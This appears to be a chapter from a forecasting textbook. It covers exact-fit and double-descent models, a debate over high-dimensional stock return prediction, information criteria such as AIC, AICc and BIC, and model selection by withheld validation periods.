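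A forecaster with monthly sales of 12, 15, 14, 18 and 17 might use two lags and look for the earlier pair of values most similar to the latest pair, 18 and 17. That pair is 14 and 18, which was followed by 17, so the forecast is 17. A second forecaster matches the latest change instead. Sales have just fallen by 1, as they did when they went from 15 to 14. After that earlier fall they rose by 4, so the second forecast is 17 + 4 = 21. Both methods reproduce all three targets in the training table exactly, so their in-sample errors are zero and cannot help to choose between 17 and 21.

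In-sample error cannot rank models that interpolate, meaning that they fit the training data exactly, because they all have an in-sample error of zero. It does at least order nested models that fit less than perfectly, though the order may be misleading. Adding the optimism formula's correction to each score does not help, because interpolating models all have $n$ effective degrees of freedom and so receive the same correction, $2\sigma^2$. These models can differ only in their predictions at predictor values that were not in the training data, and forecasting depends on those predictions.

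A model that fits the past exactly can still forecast well. Suppose the training period contains a row almost identical to the present one. The one-nearest-neighbour forecast copies the noise in that past observation, and the coming observation has its own noise, so the forecast MSE is about $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. If noise is 1% of the variance of a series, as it might be for hourly electricity demand, the MSE is 2% of the variance, which most users would welcome. If the series is pure noise, the same method has twice the MSE of forecasting the mean, although its in-sample error is zero in both cases. Averaging ten equally similar neighbours would cut the forecast MSE to $1.1\sigma^2$ but worsen the fit.

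Large neural networks can also fit pure noise exactly, so a perfect fit is not evidence of a pattern in the data. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels in a data set with random ones, and modern networks could still reach zero training error.

### Which perfect fit the procedure selects

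A regression with more predictors than observations has infinitely many exact fits. The smallest example has one observation, with predictor values 1 and 2 and a target of 5. Any coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ with $b_1+2b_2=5$ fit it perfectly:

| Coefficients | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Forecast for predictor values 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
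| 0 and 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Of all the exact fits, the second has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and the third has the smallest sum of absolute values. Software has to select one, often without reporting the choice to the user. Hastie and colleagues point out that the usual step-by-step fitting of a linear model ends at the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients if the coefficients start at zero and the steps are small enough. They call this fit ridgeless because it is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty shrinks to zero.

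Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, compared the two selection rules on stock portfolios. They used 180 months of training data and up to 432 million candidate factors, each a portfolio built from characteristics of the stocks. The sum-of-squares rule spreads weight over all the factors, while the absolute-value rule uses at most 180 of them. Both solutions fitted the training data exactly, but they performed differently on later data. With fewer candidates, the spread-out solution did better. With all 432 million, the sparse solution did slightly better, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.59 against 3.53. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above a safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return. Because this margin is small and the better rule depended on the number of candidates, the result does not show that sparse models are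 better in general.

### Why forecast error can peak and then fall

The steep rise in least-squares forecast error near the point where parameters equal observations, seen in the previous section, need not continue. Beyond that point the error can fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Hastie and colleagues worked out the curve for the ridgeless fit. In their simplest case the predictors are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, the rows are independent, and all $p$ predictors belong in the model. Write $\gamma=p/n$ for the number of predictors per observation, $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance, and $r^2$ for the sum of the squared true coefficients, which here equals the variance of the predictable part of the target. For large samples,

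$$\text{forecast error}=\begin{cases}\sigma^2+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2ex] \sigma^2+r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

The next table applies the formula to 60 observations with a noise variance of 1.

| Predictors | In-sample error | Forecast error, nothing to predict ($r^2=0$) | Forecast error, strong signal ($r^2=4$) |
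|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 60 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 72 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| 120 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 600 | 0 | 1.11 | 4.71 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Always forecasting the mean | | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The peak comes from the noise. With 60 observations and 60 predictors there is generally one exact fit, and its coefficients must be large enough to match every noisy value. These large coefficients produce erratic forecasts from new predictor values. With 600 predictors there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest coefficients spreads the same noise thinly over hundreds of them. The noise's contribution to forecast error is the term $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$, which shrinks as predictors are added.

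The other term, $r^2(1-1/\gamma)$, grows with $p$ because 60 rows of data carry information about the true coefficients in only 60 of $p$ directions. The ridgeless fit sets the components in the remaining directions to zero. On average it recovers a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of the true coefficients, which is one tenth when there are 600 predictors. Far beyond the peak, the fitted coefficients contain little noise and little signal, so the forecasts approach the mean. The second descent can be misleading, because in the middle column forecast error falls from infinity to 1.00 even though the data contain nothing to predict.

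With a strong signal, the error beyond the peak is lowest at 120 predictors, where it is 4.00, compared with 5.00 for the mean. Beating the mean beyond the peak requires $r^2$ to exceed $\sigma^2$, so that more than half of the target's variance is predictable. If less than half is predictable, the ridgeless fit in this setting forecasts worse than the mean at every size beyond the peak, and its error can at best approach the mean's.

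Each row of the table spreads the same total signal over a different number of predictors, so the table doesn't show the more realistic case of a forecaster who keeps adding predictors to one model. In that case, each addition may also supply signal that the smaller model left out. Hastie and colleagues show that the lowest error can then lie beyond the peak. They find the strongest case for large models when a few hidden factors drive both the predictors and the target. Each new predictor is then another noisy measurement of those factors, and forecast error can keep falling as the model grows.

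Noise matters in the same way in a regression on waves of different frequencies, which Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026) studied in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*. They also found an infinite error where the number of parameters equals the number of observations. If a forecaster observes half of the possible data points, the best large model has half the error of fitting nothing when there is no noise, and 1.5 times the error of fitting nothing when the noise has twice the energy of the signal.

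The shop's bending line has 58 parameters for 60 months, so it is almost at the peak in forecast error. As a rough guide, the exact regression formula gives an average squared forecast error of 59 times the noise variance for a model of that size. Removing parameters would reduce this error. In theory, adding thousands of parameters and choosing the exact fit with the smallest coefficients might also reduce it, but a forecaster would need a good reason to expect the additional parameters to carry signal.

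Ridge regression is a less drastic remedy. Hastie and colleagues prove that when predictors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, ridge regression with the best penalty forecasts better than the exact fit at every ratio of predictors to observations. But in the hidden-factor case, the best penalty for a very large model shrinks to zero, so the exact fit is the best choice. Their theory applies to neural networks only when training barely moves the weights from their starting values, so networks that develop their own features during training may behave differently.

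### Twelve thousand features and twelve months of returns

Forecasting researchers now test these ideas mainly on the stock market, and the results are in dispute. In their slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) argue against the classic advice to use as few parameters as will represent the data adequately. In their published article, *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), they argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. They support this with a theoretical proof and results for the US stock market.

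One of their models starts with 15 predictors, including interest rates, valuation ratios and the previous month's return. It multiplies the predictors by random weights, adds them up, and takes the sine and cosine of the sum. Repeating this 6,000 times produces 12,000 features. The model then exactly fits the returns from only the last twelve months and forecasts the next month's return. A trading strategy that invests in proportion to the forecast performed well on later data. Twelve months is a very short training period for predictors that barely change within a year.

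Nagel's *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) explains the performance without assuming that the model discovered predictive patterns. When a ridgeless regression has more predictors than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the past returns in the training window, and the weights depend only on the predictors. A past month gets more weight if its predictors resemble today's. This is a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour method, with weights on all twelve months instead of only the most similar one.

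With thousands of these random features, the similarity of two months whose predictors lie a distance $d$ apart is close to $e^{-2d^2}$, which is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. The final weights also depend on how similar the training months are to each other. Because the predictors move slowly, last month is usually the closest, so recent returns get the most weight. If the predictors have been calm and all distances halve, the similarity of 0.61 rises to 0.88, and the strategy takes a larger position. The result is a momentum strategy, which invests more after good returns, with smaller positions in turbulent times. Nagel argues that the procedure would build this strategy whether or not returns had any momentum.

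He tested this by altering the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. The procedure still put positive weight on recent returns, and the strategy lost money relative to its risk. In another test, he scrambled the predictors to remove most of their information about returns while keeping their persistence and their calm and turbulent periods. The strategy performed nearly as well as before. The first test is stronger evidence, because a method that had found momentum in the real returns should have found reversals in the altered ones. Both results are compatible with the strategy having made money historically, but they cast doubt on why it did and therefore on whether a forecaster should expect it to continue.

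Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, and stress that choosing the smallest exact fit restrains a model even without an explicit penalty. This last point is consistent with the formula above, but it does not by itself answer Nagel's objection, because restraint can make a forecast harmless without making it informative.

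Guo and colleagues, whose work on ridge regression the previous section described, repeated the exercise. Their only change was to include an intercept and centre the features, so that the forecasts of a heavily restrained model shrink towards the average return over the training window instead of zero. They measured the out-of-sample $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's MSE to a benchmark's MSE, and used the average of the last twelve returns as the benchmark. A positive value means the model had a lower MSE than the benchmark.

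| Test period | Out-of-sample $R^2$, 12,000 features | Sharpe ratio, 12,000 features | Sharpe ratio, historical average | Sharpe ratio, holding the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | −0.02 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 1975–2020 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1931–2020 | −0.01 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The model that fitted every training month perfectly forecast slightly worse than a plain average of the same twelve returns. Guo and colleagues also found the double-descent curve in these data, with a peak where features equalled months and a long decline afterwards. They attribute the decline to the shrinking noise term alone, as in the column with nothing to predict. (They print the signal term as $r^2\gamma/(\gamma-1)$, the inverse of the correct fraction, but their argument sets $r^2$ to zero and does not depend on it.)

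A negative $R^2$ does not by itself rule out a useful trading strategy, because squared error also increases when forecasts have the right sign but the wrong size. Suppose expected returns alternate between +1 and −1, the noise variance is 100, and a model forecasts +5 and −5. Its MSE is 116, against 101 for always forecasting zero, yet a strategy that follows its forecasts earns 5 a month on average. The Sharpe ratios in the table are therefore a necessary second check, and they also show no clear advantage over the historical average. When Guo and colleagues paired returns with blocks of predictors from randomly chosen other periods, about two thirds of these runs had a higher Sharpe ratio than the run with correctly matched data.

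Kelly and Malamud's side has a further argument about what such failures mean. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, note that a flexible model's forecast contains noise from its training data, which can hide real predictability. If the forecast is a weighted sum of past observations, the noise adds $\sigma^2 L$ to its MSE, where $L$ is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the forecasts. They derive a lower limit for the $R^2$ that someone who knew the true process could reach:

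$$R^2_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{R^2_{\text{out-of-sample}}+L}{1+L}.$$

The formula's benchmark is a forecast of zero. A one-nearest-neighbour forecaster puts a weight of 1 on a single past observation, so $L=1$. If it matches the zero forecast, at least half of the variance must be predictable, because the signal it captured has offset all the noise it copied from that observation. Applying the formula to the stock market, Chen and colleagues conclude that at least 20% of the variance of returns is predictable in principle, even though their models had a negative $R^2$. They cite only 1–2% for the best monthly forecasts. The derivation assumes that the noise has constant variance, which is a lot to assume of stock returns. Even if the conclusion holds, it concerns what some unknown model could achieve. A forecaster choosing between the models at hand still has to prefer the average to a model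 that forecasts worse.

The results also depend on the period. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, repeated the original strategy over separate 15-year spans. Its average monthly return was about 4% over the full sample, 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. They argue that links between predictors and returns change over time, which adds to forecast error whatever the model's size. Because results vary this much, good performance in one later period is modest evidence for a model, though much better evidence than a perfect fit to past data.

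On present evidence, the critics have the stronger case about the twelve-month model, but large models may still be useful for forecasting returns. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, derives a minimum ridge penalty below which a random-feature model cannot beat a forecast of zero, however strong the signal. Above that minimum, the model can beat that forecast if the signal is strong enough, and weaker signals require larger penalties. If the signal is spread evenly over all directions, no penalty is enough. Portfolios that used a penalty chosen this way outperformed a simple strategy of betting on short-term reversals.

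A model with zero in-sample error can therefore forecast well or badly. A model that fits exactly using thousands of features can be close to the best choice when a few hidden factors drive a series with fairly little noise, but worse than a twelve-month average when the series is nearly all noise. Guo and colleagues chose a penalty for each training window by testing candidates on the window's last month. In 48% of months, this method selected the largest penalty available, which is heavy enough to reduce a forecast based on 12,000 features to the historical average.

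## Penalising complexity instead of withholding data

Instead of withholding months, a forecaster can fit every candidate model to the whole series and correct its in-sample error with a penalty that grows with the number of parameters. Statisticians call the corrected score an information criterion, and the forecaster chooses the candidate with the lowest score.

### AIC, AICc and BIC

The likelihood of a model is the probability density it assigns to the observed data. Write $L$ for the highest likelihood that any parameter values can give, and $k$ for the number of estimated parameters, including the variance of the noise. The Akaike information criterion, AIC, is $2k-2\ln L$. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with constant variance, $-2\ln L$ equals $n\ln(\text{MSE})$ plus a constant, where MSE is the in-sample error. Without the constant, AIC and its two best-known relatives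 are

$$\text{AIC}=n\ln(\text{MSE})+2k,$$

$$\text{AICc}=n\ln(\text{MSE})+\frac{2kn}{n-k-1},$$

$$\text{BIC}=n\ln(\text{MSE})+k\ln n.$$

AICc is AIC with a correction for small samples, and BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, also called the Schwarz criterion.

AIC adds a penalty of $2k$ for a model with $k$ fitted parameters. The model's sum of squares on a new sample of the same length is expected to exceed its sum of squares on the training data by $2k$ times the noise variance. Hansen and Timmermann note in *Comment* that this gap motivated Akaike's penalty. If the forecaster knew the noise variance, $-2\ln L$ would be the training sum of squares divided by that variance, plus a constant, and adding $2k$ would make up for the gap on average.

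When the noise variance is unknown, the penalty multiplies the in-sample error. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, writes AIC for a linear regression as $e^{2k/n}$ times the in-sample MSE, and BIC as $n^{k/n}$ times the MSE. With 12 coefficients, 60 observations and a noise variance of 1, the expected in-sample error was 0.80. AIC multiplies this by 1.49 to give 1.19, very close to the 1.20 expected for new outcomes at the old predictor values. BIC's multiplier is 2.27. Choosing by adjusted $R^2$, which most regression software reports, amounts to multiplying by $n/(n-k)$. Here that gives 1.00, which closes only half the gap between 0.80 and 1.20.

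AIC's correction is too small for large models. With 50 coefficients it turns an in-sample error of 0.17 into 0.88, although the forecast error is 6.56. *5.5 Selecting predictors*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, warns that AIC tends to select too many predictors in short series. AICc's penalty rises without limit as $k$ approaches $n-1$. The shop's bending line has 58 coefficients and a noise variance, so $k$ is 59, and with 60 months the penalty's denominator is zero, which rules the model out. Under AIC the model remains a candidate, and if sales were pure noise around a straight line, the bending line would have a lower AIC than the straight line in about 99% of samples.

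BIC instead approximates, for large samples, how probable the data are under a model once its parameters are averaged over their plausible values. If the true process is one of a fixed list of candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches one as the series grows. This property is called consistency. AIC lacks it, because its chance of choosing too large a model does not fall to zero, but AIC is efficient. When the truth is more complicated than any candidate, it selects approximations that forecast about as well as the best available. Liu and Yang (2011) make the same distinction in *Parametric or nonparametric?*. Diebold considers consistency the less compelling property because the true process is surely never on the list. That is a good reason for a forecaster to start with AIC or AICc, but it does not show which criterion does better on sixty observations.

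### Two years of sales and five

Suppose the seasonal line has an in-sample MSE of 100 and the straight line has one of 260. Including the noise variance, the seasonal line has 14 parameters and the straight line has 3. The table gives their scores if these errors came from 24 months of data and if they came from 60.

| Months | Criterion | Straight line | Seasonal line | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
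| 24 | AIC | 139.5 | 138.5 | Seasonal |
| 24 | AICc | 140.7 | 185.2 | Straight |
| 24 | BIC | 143.0 | 155.0 | Straight |
| 60 | AIC | 339.6 | 304.3 | Seasonal |
| 60 | AICc | 340.1 | 313.6 | Seasonal |
| 60 | BIC | 345.9 | 333.6 | Seasonal |

Only differences within a row are meaningful. With 24 months, AIC chooses the seasonal line and AICc chooses the straight line. AICc's choice is more reasonable because two years give each month effect just two observations. Even if the product had no season, the expected in-sample error would be 0.92 times the noise variance for the straight line and 0.46 times for the seasonal line, a ratio of 2. The observed ratio of 2.6 is not much higher, and AIC would choose the seasonal line for a product without seasons about one time in four on 24 months of data. With 60 months, noise alone would give a ratio of about 1.2, so 2.6 is strong evidence of a season.

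AICc's margin of 44 points is nevertheless larger than the point forecasts alone would justify. The likelihood also depends on the estimated spread of the errors, which a seasonal line fitted to two years would greatly underestimate. A shop that needs only point forecasts and has reason to expect a Christmas peak could reasonably keep the seasonal line.

### When the scores are comparable

All three criteria require models fitted by maximum likelihood. Least squares maximises the likelihood when errors are Gaussian. Minimising absolute error maximises a different likelihood, for which $2n\ln(\text{MAE})$ replaces $n\ln(\text{MSE})$. *PanIC* (Nguyen, 2023) gives conditions under which consistent criteria work for any loss-minimisation problem, with or without a likelihood.

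The candidates must also be fitted to the same rows. In a 60-month series, an autoregression with one lag has 59 rows, and one with twelve lags has 48. If both have an MSE of 100, $n\ln(\text{MSE})$ is 272 for the one-lag model and 221 for the twelve-lag model, so the twelve-lag model has a 51-point advantage only because it has fewer rows. Fitting both models to the last 48 targets removes this advantage.

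Transformations cause similar trouble. A model of the logarithm of sales has much smaller errors than a model of sales because its units are smaller. To compare the two, the forecaster has to add $2\sum\ln y_t$ to the logarithmic model's score, which comes to about 553 points for sixty months of sales near 100. Even the same regression can receive different scores from different programs. *AIC calculations* (2023) explains why two functions in R disagree, a frequent question from users. A program that drops the constant $n\ln(2\pi)+n$ reports an AIC 170 points lower for 60 observations, which matters only when someone compares the result with another program's.

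Counting parameters can be contentious even for simple methods. Exponential smoothing with a trend and monthly seasons has three smoothing weights, but it also needs 13 free starting values for the level, trend and seasonal pattern. Counting these adds 26 points to AIC. *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion* (Snyder and Ord, 2009) examines arguments for and against counting them, and reports that selecting between exponential smoothing methods by AIC worked slightly better, on average, than validation on withheld data.

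### Trees, neighbours and networks stopped early

For most machine-learning methods, the parameter count is either missing or wrong. A tree with one split forecasts two group averages, but counting it as two parameters ignores the search for the split. With 60 rows and 12 lags, the fitting procedure may have searched about 700 possible splits, and searching uses up degrees of freedom, as Hansen's twenty single-predictor models showed. A nearest-neighbour forecaster has no fitted coefficients to count.

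Neural networks break both requirements. When a forecaster stops training early, the likelihood is not maximised, and the number of weights overstates how far the network has adapted to the data. The basic network in the study by Makridakis and colleagues had 78 weights, but the shortest series supplied only 58 rows of data. In that case AICc's formula gives a penalty of −416, which rewards complexity.

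Effective degrees of freedom repair some of this, because they can replace $k$ in the penalty. Averaging the five most similar of sixty rows uses about 12 of them, as the five-month moving average did, provided that each training row counts among its own neighbours. Early stopping has an equally neat answer in linear regression. Starting from zero coefficients, each independent direction in the predictors counts as

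$$1-(1-s\,d^2)^m$$

of a parameter after $m$ steps of size $s$, where $d^2$ again measures how much the data vary in that direction. If $s\,d^2$ is 0.1, the direction counts as 0.65 of a parameter after 10 steps and 0.99 after 50.

No such formula exists for a typical network. A forecaster can estimate its degrees of freedom by refitting it to slightly altered data, but this takes many refits because random starting weights also change the fitted values. The estimate still leaves out the effect of new predictor values. The derivative formula fails for trees because their fitted values jump when a split moves, so the forecaster has to estimate the covariances by simulating new noise. No finite penalty can offset an exact fit, because the logarithm of a zero in-sample error is minus infinity.

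### How a split acts as a penalty

Validation does not require a likelihood or a parameter count, but in large samples it behaves much like an information criterion. Which criterion it resembles depends on the share of the series that the forecaster predicts.

Suppose a model of the mean forecasts each observation as the average of the $t$ observations before it. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1+1/t)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Over a series of length $n$, the $1/t$ terms add up to roughly $\ln n$, so estimating this one parameter adds about $\sigma^2\ln n$ to the total squared error, which is BIC's penalty in units of the noise variance. Wei (1992), in *On Predictive Least Squares Principles*, showed that choosing the model with the smallest accumulated squared prediction error can be consistent, and studied its large-sample equivalence with BIC.

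If the forecaster predicts only the second half of the series, the $1/t$ terms add up to $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however long the series is. Because this penalty stays fixed, it cannot drive the chance of choosing a useless parameter to zero. *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* (Kilian and Inoue, 2003) found that standard split-sample comparisons have a positive probability of selecting models with too many parameters, even in large samples. *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) notes that validation over a fixed proportion of the data works like AIC, while validation over a proportion approaching the whole series works like a consistent criterion. *Accumulated Prediction Errors, Information Criteria and Optimal Forecasting for Autoregressive Time Series* (Ing, 2007) examined starting points between these extremes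 for autoregressions with infinitely many lags.

The connection can be made exact for nested regressions. A Wald statistic measures how much the additional parameters improve the fit, in units of the noise variance. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, consider one-step forecasts from models refitted at every step, with the first fraction $\rho$ of the series reserved for the initial fit. With $q$ additional parameters and constant noise variance, the larger model's advantage over the remaining observations is, in large samples,

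$$W_{\text{full}}-W_{\text{initial}}+q\ln\rho.$$

The larger model therefore wins a half-split comparison if its Wald statistic grows by more than $0.69q$ when the second half of the data is added. It wins on AIC if the full-sample statistic exceeds $2q$. For one useless parameter, the large-sample chance of wrongly choosing the larger model is about 21% with the half split and 16% with AIC. These error rates are similar, but the two methods often err on different series because the split comparison subtracts the first half's Wald statistic.

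### Simulations with AR(1) and ARMA(1,1)

Large-sample results say little about a series of fifty observations, so Costantini and Kunst simulated the choice. Their main experiment generated data from

$$x_t=\phi x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t-\theta\varepsilon_{t-1},$$

with Gaussian noise, for many combinations of $\phi$ and $\theta$. This is an ARMA(1,1) process, an autoregression with one lag that also carries over part of the previous step's noise. If $\theta$ is zero, it reduces to the simpler AR(1). For each combination they simulated 1,000 series of 50 and 100 observations. One strategy predicted the second half of each series one step at a time, refitting both models at every step, and chose the model with the smaller MSE. The other chose the model with the lower AIC on the full sample. The chosen model then forecast one further observation, and the error on that observation was the measure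 of success.

AR(1) often forecast better even when ARMA(1,1) was the true model, because estimating a small $\theta$ from 50 observations adds more forecast error than leaving it out. With 100 observations, this happened over a smaller range of parameter values. An ideal method would therefore choose the wrong model fairly often, which is one more reason to doubt that a forecaster should want consistency.

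Choosing models by validation gave better forecasts when AR(1) was correct or nearly so, particularly with 50 observations, while AIC gave better forecasts when the moving-average term was strong and did better relative to validation with 100 observations. Both methods chose the larger model about 20% of the time when it was unnecessary, in line with the large-sample figures. Costantini and Kunst mildly preferred AIC because it is quick to compute and seemed better at identifying the series on which the larger model would help. They did not test AICc, but with 50 observations it would raise the penalty for the additional parameter only from 2 to about 2.3.

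In another experiment, the data came from an ARMA(2,2) process and the candidates were two simpler models, AR(2) and ARMA(1,1). These have the same number of parameters, so AIC picks the one with the better in-sample fit. Across 48 combinations of coefficients with 100 observations, AIC led to the lower forecast error in 35 and validation in 8, with 5 ties to three decimals. With 200 observations, AIC did better in 25 and validation in 8, with 15 ties. Most of the differences were below 2%. In-sample error can therefore be a good guide when choosing between two small models of equal size, since neither has more room to fit noise.

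Two further experiments simulated economic data. One used a model of US output growth whose coefficients switch between recessions and expansions. The other used a three-variable model of the British economy, and the forecaster predicted inflation.

| Data | Observations | Validation | AIC | Always AR | Always ARMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output growth (MSE × 10,000) | 100 | 1.113 | 1.131 | 1.115 | 1.133 |
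| US output growth (MSE × 10,000) | 200 | 1.041 | 1.041 | 1.037 | 1.044 |
| British inflation (MSE) | 100 | 0.183 | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.197 |
| British inflation (MSE) | 200 | 0.191 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.206 |

Always using the autoregression matched or beat both selection methods, except in the first row, where it was negligibly worse. When two candidates are this close, choosing between them adds noise. The differences between validation and AIC are also small relative to the sampling error. An MSE averaged over 1,000 Gaussian errors is uncertain by about 4.5%, although using the same series for both strategies makes the comparison less uncertain.

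Many forecasters accept the larger model only if its lead in validation is statistically significant at 5%. This test improved forecasts in some small samples but more often made them worse. Costantini and Kunst (2021) report in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, the published version of the study, that validation without such a test did best in many cases. When there are few candidates, a forecaster can reasonably choose the model that does best in validation without testing whether its lead is significant.

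### The dispute over splitting the sample

Diebold objects to splitting the sample because it discards information. He co-invented the standard test for comparing the accuracy of two sets of forecasts, and he complains that researchers now use it to compare models, although better tools exist for that. In the textbook case of two nested Gaussian regressions, the most powerful test uses the residuals from the full sample. Bayesian comparison also conditions on all the data. Predicting nearly every observation in turn has a large-sample justification, but BIC has the same justification, takes less work and uses all the data. He still sees a smaller role for split-sample comparisons, which can show when a model did well, for instance in recessions but not in expansions.

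Hansen and Timmermann calculate that reserving three quarters of a series for the initial fit, instead of one quarter, weakens the test as much as discarding 42% of the sample. Inoue and Kilian, in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2007), use the difference in power between full-sample and withheld-data tests to explain why predictors are often significant in the full sample but not in the withheld part. They argue that the weaker test has often missed a real effect, whereas researchers usually conclude that the full-sample result was spurious. The exception they give is a predictor whose effect is $-c$ in the first half of a series and $+c$ in the second. The full-sample estimate then averages to zero, and only the split comparison could detect an effect, but they consider such an exact reversal unrealistic.

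Hansen and Timmermann, in their comment on Diebold, defend splitting the data as protection against data mining, the practice of trying many specifications and reporting the best. They simulated 50 observations of pure noise and a pool of useless predictors, and compared every model with exactly four predictors against the correct model with none. A single four-predictor model has a 5% chance of reducing the in-sample sum of squares by at least 9.49 noise variances. To have a 5% chance of the same improvement on independent data, a researcher must try all 4,845 four-predictor models from a pool of 20. With a pool of 25, the chance of finding that improvement in-sample exceeds 70%.

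Penalties do not remove this problem. When the noise variance is known, AIC accepts four additional parameters if they reduce the sum of squares by more than 8 noise variances, so in the same search it would accept a useless model even more often than 70% of the time. BIC's threshold for 50 observations is higher, at 15.6 noise variances, but it too depends only on the size of the winning model, not on how many others the researcher tried. Diebold concedes in the published article that split-sample comparisons may be less vulnerable to data mining than various popular full-sample ones.

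That protection depends on larger models being left at a disadvantage by the error that estimation adds to their forecasts. Some tests compensate for this error, and Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge that the case for splitting the sample is then weaker. They also acknowledge that someone could try different split points until one gives the desired answer.

Much of the disagreement arises because people are asking different questions. Some want to know whether an additional predictor has any effect, which is a question about the true coefficients, and a test on the full sample has more power to detect one. A forecaster wants to know whether the model will forecast better with coefficients estimated from the data at hand, and a real but small effect may not be worth estimating. AIC and AICc address the second question using all the data, so the case for them is strong when the candidates are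 a few small regressions. The case is weaker when the list is long or includes a neural network.

Kilian and Inoue show that information criteria and split-sample comparisons can both select a model that forecasts worse than the best candidate when there is structural change that the models don't account for.

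## How a validation period withheld from fitting works

A forecaster can use a validation period to score a straight line, a tree and a neural network in the same way. Before fitting any of them, the forecaster has to decide which errors to measure and which months to withhold.

### The procedure for the shop's sixty months

The owner needs forecasts for the next twelve months, so the horizons are 1 to 12, and the forecaster has chosen the MSE as the error measure. Both choices are made before comparing models because either can change which model is selected. *Sliding simulation* chooses a separate model for each horizon by its accuracy on withheld data. On 111 series from an early forecasting contest, the M-Competition, it beat the contest's best method by a large margin. The shop could use one model for the next three months and another for the rest of the year, though each choice would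 then be based on fewer forecast errors.

The forecaster next cuts the series in order of time. In this timeline each letter stands for three months, with T for training, V for validation and X for test:

```
TTTTTTTTTTTTVVVVXXXX
```

The forecaster fits the three candidates to months 1–36, then forecasts months 37–48 without using any sales from those months. The forecaster chooses the candidate with the lowest MSE over those twelve months, provided it also beats the seasonal naive forecast. The forecaster then refits the chosen model to months 1–48, forecasts months 49–60 and computes the MSE once, to give the owner an estimate of forecast error. Finally, the forecaster refits the model to all sixty months and forecasts the coming year.

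Refitting recomputes a model's parameters but keeps its form. For a neural network, the form includes settings such as the number of units and training steps. The forecaster keeps the settings that did best in validation and retrains the weights on the fitting and validation periods combined.

### Why fitting noise no longer improves the score

Write a validation observation as $y=f+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is what someone who knew the true process would have forecast at the origin, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The squared error of a forecast $\hat{y}$ is then

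$$(y-\hat{y})^2=\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon(f-\hat{y})+(f-\hat{y})^2.$$

The term $\varepsilon^2$ is the same for every candidate. The term $(f-\hat{y})^2$ is the candidate's own error, which grows when the model misses a pattern or fits noise. In the training period, the fitted value follows the noise, so the product $2\varepsilon(f-\hat{y})$ is negative on average, and its average size is the optimism. In the validation period, the parameters come from earlier data, so if the new noise is independent of the old, the product averages zero however flexible the model is.

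Deceptive noise, as Hansen calls it, therefore no longer improves the score. In the ordinary January, sales were 6, 1, 4, −2 and 6 units above the straight line in successive years. A January effect estimated from the first three years is 3.67 units, and it lowers their sum of squared errors from 53 to 12.7. In the fourth year, it raises the squared error from 4 to 32.1.

For a product whose sales are pure noise around a straight line, the expected errors of the straight line and the seasonal line follow exactly from the dates. With the noise variance as the unit, they are:

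| Candidate | In-sample error, months 1–36 | Expected error, months 37–48 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| Seasonal line | 0.64 | 1.50 |
| Bending line | 0.06 | about 35 |

The figure for the bending line comes from the regression formula for randomly drawn predictors. It is probably too low, because the forecasts extend the line's last slope for a year, and that slope is very noisy. Either way, validation reverses the models' in-sample ranking. If the product does have a seasonal pattern, the straight line's error rises by the variance of that pattern, and the seasonal line forecasts better once that variance exceeds about a third of the noise variance.

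These are averages, and a single year can differ from them. If the fourth January had been 6 units above the line, like the fifth, the useless January effect would have reduced the squared error from 36 to 5.4. Twelve months are enough to reject the bending line almost every time, but with pure noise around a straight line, the seasonal line would wrongly come out ahead of it about one time in six.

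### A search through useless predictors

Clark used simulations to test whether later data expose predictors that a search has picked up by chance. The target depended only on its own previous value and noise. Each search started with a regression containing ten predictors unrelated to the target, dropped the least significant, refitted, and continued until every remaining predictor was significant at the 10% level. With 100 observations, the search kept at least one useless predictor in 70% of 5,000 simulations, and in 92% when it started with twenty.

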